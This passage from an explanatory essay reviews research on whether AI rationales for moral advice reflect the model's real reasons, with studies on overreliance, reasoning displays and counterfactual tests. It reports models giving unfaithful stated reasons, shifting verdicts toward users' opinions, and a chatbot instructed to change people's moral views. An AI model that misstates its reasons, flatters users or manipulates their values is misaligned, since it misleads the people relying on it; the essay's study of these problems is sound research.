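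*Critical or Compliant?* is a better guide to the 85%, because some of its rationales defended verdicts that most people would reject. When a rationale had no errors, 96% of readers found nothing wrong with it if the verdict was the expected one, and 73% if it was the opposite. With those figures, the nurse's confidence rises from 60% to 66%. Even that increase is probably too large, since some readers will have reported errors only because they disliked the conclusion, and the nurse's 60% already includes her own view of the conclusion.

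The verdicts themselves are also unstable. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* reports that models' answers to moral dilemmas depended on whether the question was worded so that a given choice meant "yes" or "no", a bias that people did not show. Maier, one of the researchers, warned that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling". If the wording swayed the verdict, a good argument for it is no sign that it is right.

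Landes could reply that a careful reader checks that Anna did come in first and decides how much that should count, without treating the rationale as a sign of anything. This is a good reply for arguments that are new to her, and Landes reports that advice from GPT-4o once settled a dilemma he had been unsure about. But it assumes readers can tell sound moral arguments from merely convincing ones, and the evidence on that is not encouraging. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* adds that claims such as "stealing is bad" feel more like facts than opinions, which affects how people receive advice with a lot of moral justification.

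### The reasons for Bernard

Suppose the nurse never misjudges an argument. The model gives her two true reasons for choosing Anna, who came in first and has more years ahead of her. Its explanation leaves out that Bernard is on the ward only because the hospital cancelled his operation last week, and that his disabled wife depends on him. If the nurse had weighed all four reasons, she would have chosen Bernard. So she reaches the wrong answer by her own standards, even though she judged everything she read correctly.

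This objection applies to any one-sided rationale, including a faithful one. If a model decided only by age, a faithful rationale would give only that reason. Unfaithfulness makes things worse because the nurse may take the rationale as a record of how the model weighed the case, and infer from the omission of Bernard's wife that his wife didn't count for much. She can't infer that if the model generated the text to support Anna, and she should look for the other side herself.

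How much harm a one-sided explanation does depends on whether the reader can supply the other side's reasons herself. Readers of the bridge dilemma already know the main reasons on both sides, but on policy questions they may not know much of the other side's case. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford describes the pessimistic view that persuading people with facts leads to an arms race, in which each political camp gathers its own facts and makes them up when it runs out. He doubts that facts will lose all their value, and points out that something like this already happens without language models.

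A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), argues that the thinking behind a text matters to readers, even when two people write identical texts after thinking in quite different ways. Its reason is that most of what people tell each other is hard to check, which leaves everyone exposed to those who lie or filter the evidence. Readers protect themselves by asking follow-up questions and remembering who has been right before. According to the essay, text from a language model offers neither protection, because there is no thinker behind it to question.

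That claim is too strong for moral advice. The nurse can ask the chatbot for the best argument for Bernard and will probably get a good one, which she can judge as she judged the argument for Anna. But she can't rely on a follow-up question to find out why the model chose Anna, because the answer will be another rationale.

### Choosing an adviser for next time

People also use an adviser's reasons to predict what it will recommend in other cases. A nurse who reads the argument about the queue will expect the model to favour whoever comes in first tomorrow. If the model actually decides by age, her expectation is wrong, though today's argument may still be good. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help with such predictions. In their moral dilemmas, explanations removed only 6% of prediction errors on average.

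Park and colleagues' study of value-based advice examined how people choose an adviser after reading its reasons. Their 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. Under every dilemma, three chatbots gave advice:

- One recommended the option that the participant's stronger value favoured, and argued from that value.
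- Another recommended the same option but argued from the competing value.
- The remaining chatbot argued from the participant's stronger value but recommended the *opposite* option.

Asked which of the three they would consult about a similar decision, participants chose the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite 40% of the time. They chose the one that matched on both counts 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29%. Then they considered new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job candidates, without seeing what the chatbots would do. They could now turn all three down:

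| Role of the chatbot | Same values, opposite decision | Same values, same decision | Other values, same decision | Refused all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, personal tasks | 29% | 41% | 30% | 11% |
| Consult, tasks affecting others | 36% | 34% | 30% | 13% |
| Draft advice to a friend | 29% | 38% | 32% | 27% |
| Act, personal tasks | 33% | 34% | 33% | 37% |
| Act, tasks affecting others | 34% | 32% | 34% | 40% |

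(The shares for the three chatbots leave out the refusals.)

The preference for the chatbot that recommended the opposite disappeared in the new tasks, where it lost 12.9 points relative to the chatbot that matched on both counts. Park and colleagues suggest that people reading advice may welcome an alternative that starts from what they care about, but examine the decisions more closely when a chatbot will do more for them. That is possible, but the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would have done in the dilemmas. The "opposite" recommendation may therefore often have been the one a participant would have chosen anyway.

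The study gives little support to the idea that people choose an adviser for new tasks by its reasons. In the fairest comparison, two chatbots made the same recommendations for different reasons. People chose the one that shared their values 4.9 percentage points more often in the new tasks, but the margin of error runs from about 4 points less often to 14 points more often. Perhaps they noticed that an appeal to a value is little help in predicting a recommendation. In the birthday dilemma, caring about a friend was an argument both for going to the party and for staying at home. A definite rule, such as first come, first served, would help people predict the next case better, but would also mislead them more if it were unfaithful.

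The study used rationales written for it, and each chatbot argued from the same assigned value in all eight dilemmas. Participants who preferred a chatbot for its values were therefore responding to something consistent, even if only in its arguments. A real chatbot with unfaithful explanations could appeal to friendship in every reply while something else determined its verdicts. Someone who only consults it can still read each recommendation and reject it. If she lets it screen job candidates for her, she may never see the individual decisions and can rely only on the expectations she formed from its earlier reasons.

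People became more cautious as they gave up more control. They refused all three chatbots in 12% of the choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. The tasks were the same for consulting and acting, so the difference between those two comes from the role. Even so, in 62% of the choices about acting, people were willing to let one of the chatbots act for them based on what it had written about eight other dilemmas. The choices were hypothetical, and the study gave participants no reason to suspect that a chatbot's stated reasons might not be its real ones.

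## Which ways of giving reasons reduce misplaced trust?

No published experiment seems to have tested the obvious remedy for unfaithful rationales, which is to warn people about them. Researchers have instead tried making readers think before they accept an answer and changing how the reasons look. A company could also test its model's reasons and show users the result. Nearly all the experiments have used questions with right answers, so most of what follows about moral verdicts is inference.

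### Answering before the AI does

People who see an AI's answer first tend to start their own reasoning from it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this with "cognitive forcing functions", an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs are meant to make doctors think again.

The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants saw its suggestions at once, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

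| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy barely changed. By a rough calculation from these averages, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The last column pools the three ways of making people think. The researchers found no significant difference between them, so there is no reason here to prefer answering first over the other two.

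Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had all 400 of their participants answer first. The participants tackled difficult logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and guessed how many beans were in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good about as often as it was bad. One group saw only the advice, and the others saw it with one of these changes:

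- a reminder to verify the information;
- red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability;
- an argument that pointed to the answer without stating it.

Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much answering first helps. It does show how much misplaced trust can remain afterwards. On the logic questions, people whose own answer conflicted with wrong advice switched to it 56% of the time when nothing was added. (Only 36% of first answers were right, so many of these people swapped one wrong answer for another.)

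| Added to the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Good decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 110 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 127 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 114 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 121 |

The last column is calculated for 100 pieces of right advice and 100 of wrong advice. A good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. With highlighting, people rejected 18 more pieces of wrong advice but also 14 more pieces of right advice, a net gain of four good decisions. Overreliance can therefore fall while decisions hardly improve overall. Here, readers became warier of all the advice and only slightly better at telling which of it was wrong.

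The reminder was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed (p = 0.04). But there were only two logic questions, the improvement did not recur with the jars, and the researchers made many comparisons, so it is too early to conclude that a one-line reminder works.

### Does answering first protect moral judgments?

Several experiments on moral questions had people answer first, and the AI still changed many of their minds. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan to judge the switch and bridge versions of the trolley dilemma, then showed each person a ChatGPT argument against their judgment. About 32% reversed their judgment on the switch and 37% on the bridge. Some might have done so without the argument, and the study had no comparison group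 that judged twice without seeing one.

In another 2026 study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people rated moral scenarios before discussing some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. The chatbot shifted ratings in both directions, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Ratings did not change after conversations with a neutral chatbot, although participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

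Neither study included people who saw the AI's view before forming their own. Answering first may therefore have reduced the AI's influence without eliminating it, as it seems to have done with the meals.

Answering first also helps people notice when advice changes their minds on moral questions. In the first trolley experiment with ChatGPT, people underestimated how much the advice had influenced them. If a nurse writes down "Bernard" before seeing the AI's advice and then switches to Anna, she knows that she changed her mind. She may be right to switch, and either way she can ask herself why she did.

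### Plain steps or a plan?

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of displaying a model's reasoning. The 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, saw GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or factual research. In one part, the researchers inserted a single error into some of the solutions and asked participants to find it.

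| Format | Favourite overall | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Located the inserted error | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
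| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Plain steps did best on everything except popularity. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats that serve them worse, but the preference is slight, with 13 people favouring the plan and 11 the plain steps. There were also few false alarms. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit two mistakes in 26 and five in 24, a difference that could easily be chance.

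The difference in how well readers located errors is more convincing, at least between the plain steps and the plan, because those two formats had errors in the same problems. The last two formats also had errors in factual problems, so their scores are harder to compare. Perhaps a plan gives readers a second thing to check, or makes the solution look more orderly than it is.

The trust ratings can't show whether any format prevents misplaced trust, because participants rated their willingness to rely on the reasoning for one problem and looked for errors in another. High trust in plain steps is good only if the steps are sound.

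The study included no moral questions, and the errors it tested were wrong calculations and false premises. Plain steps might help a nurse notice that an argument contradicts itself, but not that a complete and consistent argument is unfaithful.

Other changes to the form of explanations have similar limits. Seeing arguments on both sides made people more cautious about exam answers, and Kim and colleagues found that links to sources reduced agreement with wrong factual answers. Readers ranked fake explanations lower when they compared several side by side, though perhaps only because the fake ones sounded worse. Park and colleagues found that people reported more errors in moral arguments with a hedged tone, but their trust hardly changed. Of these changes, only the hedged tone has been tested on moral verdicts.

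On dilemmas, a clearer or more balanced rationale will not remove the influence of the recommendation itself, unless its arguments for the other side are strong enough to counteract it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an experiment in which a recommendation without an argument moved people at least as much as one with an argument.

### Changing the case in front of the user

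None of these remedies tells readers whether the stated reasons are the real ones. A company that deploys a model could find out more by running the basic test for unfaithful rationales automatically. In the ventilator case, it might work like this:

1. The nurse enters the case, and the model recommends Anna because she came in first.
2. The system makes copies of the case that each change one detail, such as the order of arrival or the patients' ages.
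3. It puts the original and each copy to the model ten times, without showing the model its earlier answers.
4. It shows the nurse how often each version produced the same verdict.

With invented numbers, she might see this:

| Version of the case | Verdicts for Anna out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 |
| Bernard came in first | 9 |
| Anna is 71 and Bernard is 34 | 1 |

Age made a large difference but order of arrival didn't, so the nurse now knows that the stated reason didn't produce the verdict. If the system had asked only once, the stray verdict in the top row might have looked like an effect.

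The display would not show her whether age *should* count. It would also miss any detail that the system left unchanged, such as a phrase that made Bernard sound difficult. Changing details in pairs would catch cases where either of two details would have been enough for the verdict, but ten details make 45 pairs. Running the original, each single change and each pair ten times would take 560 runs for one question. The company also chooses which changes to show, so it could leave out the embarrassing ones.

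On policy questions it is harder to choose which details to change, because a question about closing a city centre to cars may contain few. But the conversation often includes the user's opinion, and models tend to shift their verdicts towards it. The system could remove the opinion and ask the model again. If the verdict changes, the user learns that it partly depended on her opinion.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how a model would answer a changed version of a factual question, with and without its explanation. With the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy improved only modestly and unevenly. Showing them the model's actual answer to the changed question would have removed the need to guess.

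Evidence that people benefit from seeing changed cases is mixed, and it comes from other kinds of AI. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment by Le and colleagues in which people were more accurate when told how changes to a case would affect the system's confidence than when given no explanation. But the experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm earlier benefits of explanations that give a single changed value. According to that paper's subtitle, the benefits come from explanations that give a range of values.

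In the bail study, the closest evidence on an official decision, only one of the six law students who could question the system about race then trusted it. No experiment seems to have shown people a language model's moral verdict together with its verdict on an altered version of the case.

A simpler option would be to display a faithfulness score for each model, such as the share of influential hints it acknowledges in Young's tests. But that score is an average over exam questions with planted hints, it depends heavily on who judges the acknowledgments, and it can't identify which of a model's replies are unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes another test, which is to cut short, corrupt or paraphrase a reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. This can show that an answer depends on the trace, but not that the trace mentions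 everything else the answer depends on. It also can't be used on a post-hoc rationale, which is written after the verdict.

### How often do people question an answer?

A display of changed cases helps only people who look at it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give some idea of how often users question chatbots. They had a language model classify 489,283 replies that people had sent to chatbots in two public collections of conversations. About three quarters responded to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of those replies, 28.7% questioned the claim or recommendation, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing it.

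The questioning was unevenly spread. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users raised questions or objections in over 70% of the exchanges. Users were often sceptical when asking for technical help but seldom when asking for help with writing.

People also had little to check. The chatbots appealed to research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers people were responding to, but included a web address in only 1.33%. The detector for appeals to authority was often wrong, and Biswas and Lin estimate the true ratio of these appeals to web addresses is between 10 and 20 to one.

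People asked questions and raised objections more often after answers that included a disclaimer or suggested checking than after other answers. This fits the idea that reminders encourage scrutiny, but chatbots may add disclaimers to answers that people would have questioned anyway.

The 28.7% doesn't measure how many people check what a chatbot tells them. The records don't show whether someone looked up a claim elsewhere, and they count moving on without comment as acceptance, even if the user privately disagreed. They leave out answers that users didn't reply to, including those they copied and used. They also don't show whether the chatbot was right, so the figure could be too high or too low. The study doesn't report moral questions separately.

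More questioning would help users spot false claims and weak arguments, but to detect unfaithful reasons they need a test that doesn't rely on the model's own account.

### What the remedies cost

Every remedy that makes people warier risks making them reject good advice, and this does more harm when the AI is usually right. Suppose that, on the logic questions, 100 pieces of advice conflict with the reader's own answer and 90 of them are right. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, highlighting uncertain words would lead them to reject about two more pieces of wrong advice and about 13 more pieces of right advice. That is worthwhile only if following wrong advice is at least seven times as bad as ignoring right advice, which may be true of a drug dose but probably isn't true of a dinner recipe.

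The extra effort also has drawbacks. Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt at the jar task, people who had to work out the answer themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who were simply given the answer. Many ignored the advice altogether. All three additions that Bo and colleagues tested made people rate the advice as less helpful. The reminder took the least time, but users may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

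Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy hard thinking gained most from being made to think before seeing the AI's suggestions, but they trusted and liked those versions less than the ones that showed suggestions immediately. Among older people in the Japanese study, those with lower cognitive test scores were more likely to give in to ChatGPT's argument about the bridge. A remedy that relies on effort may therefore do least for the people who need it most, and companies have little reason to adopt one that their keenest users dislike. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using this approach only when it is likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain.

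Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so nobody can count how much good advice people reject because of a remedy. A remedy that halves the influence of an AI's recommendation may have protected people from deferring to it, or it may have stopped them from learning from its arguments.

Showing a changed case takes computing time, and testing for the influence of race or religion may require sensitive data. Changed cases could also make people too distrustful. If the nurse learns that the queue played no part in the verdict and also dismisses the argument about the queue, she may give Bernard a ventilator that should have gone to Anna by her own standards.
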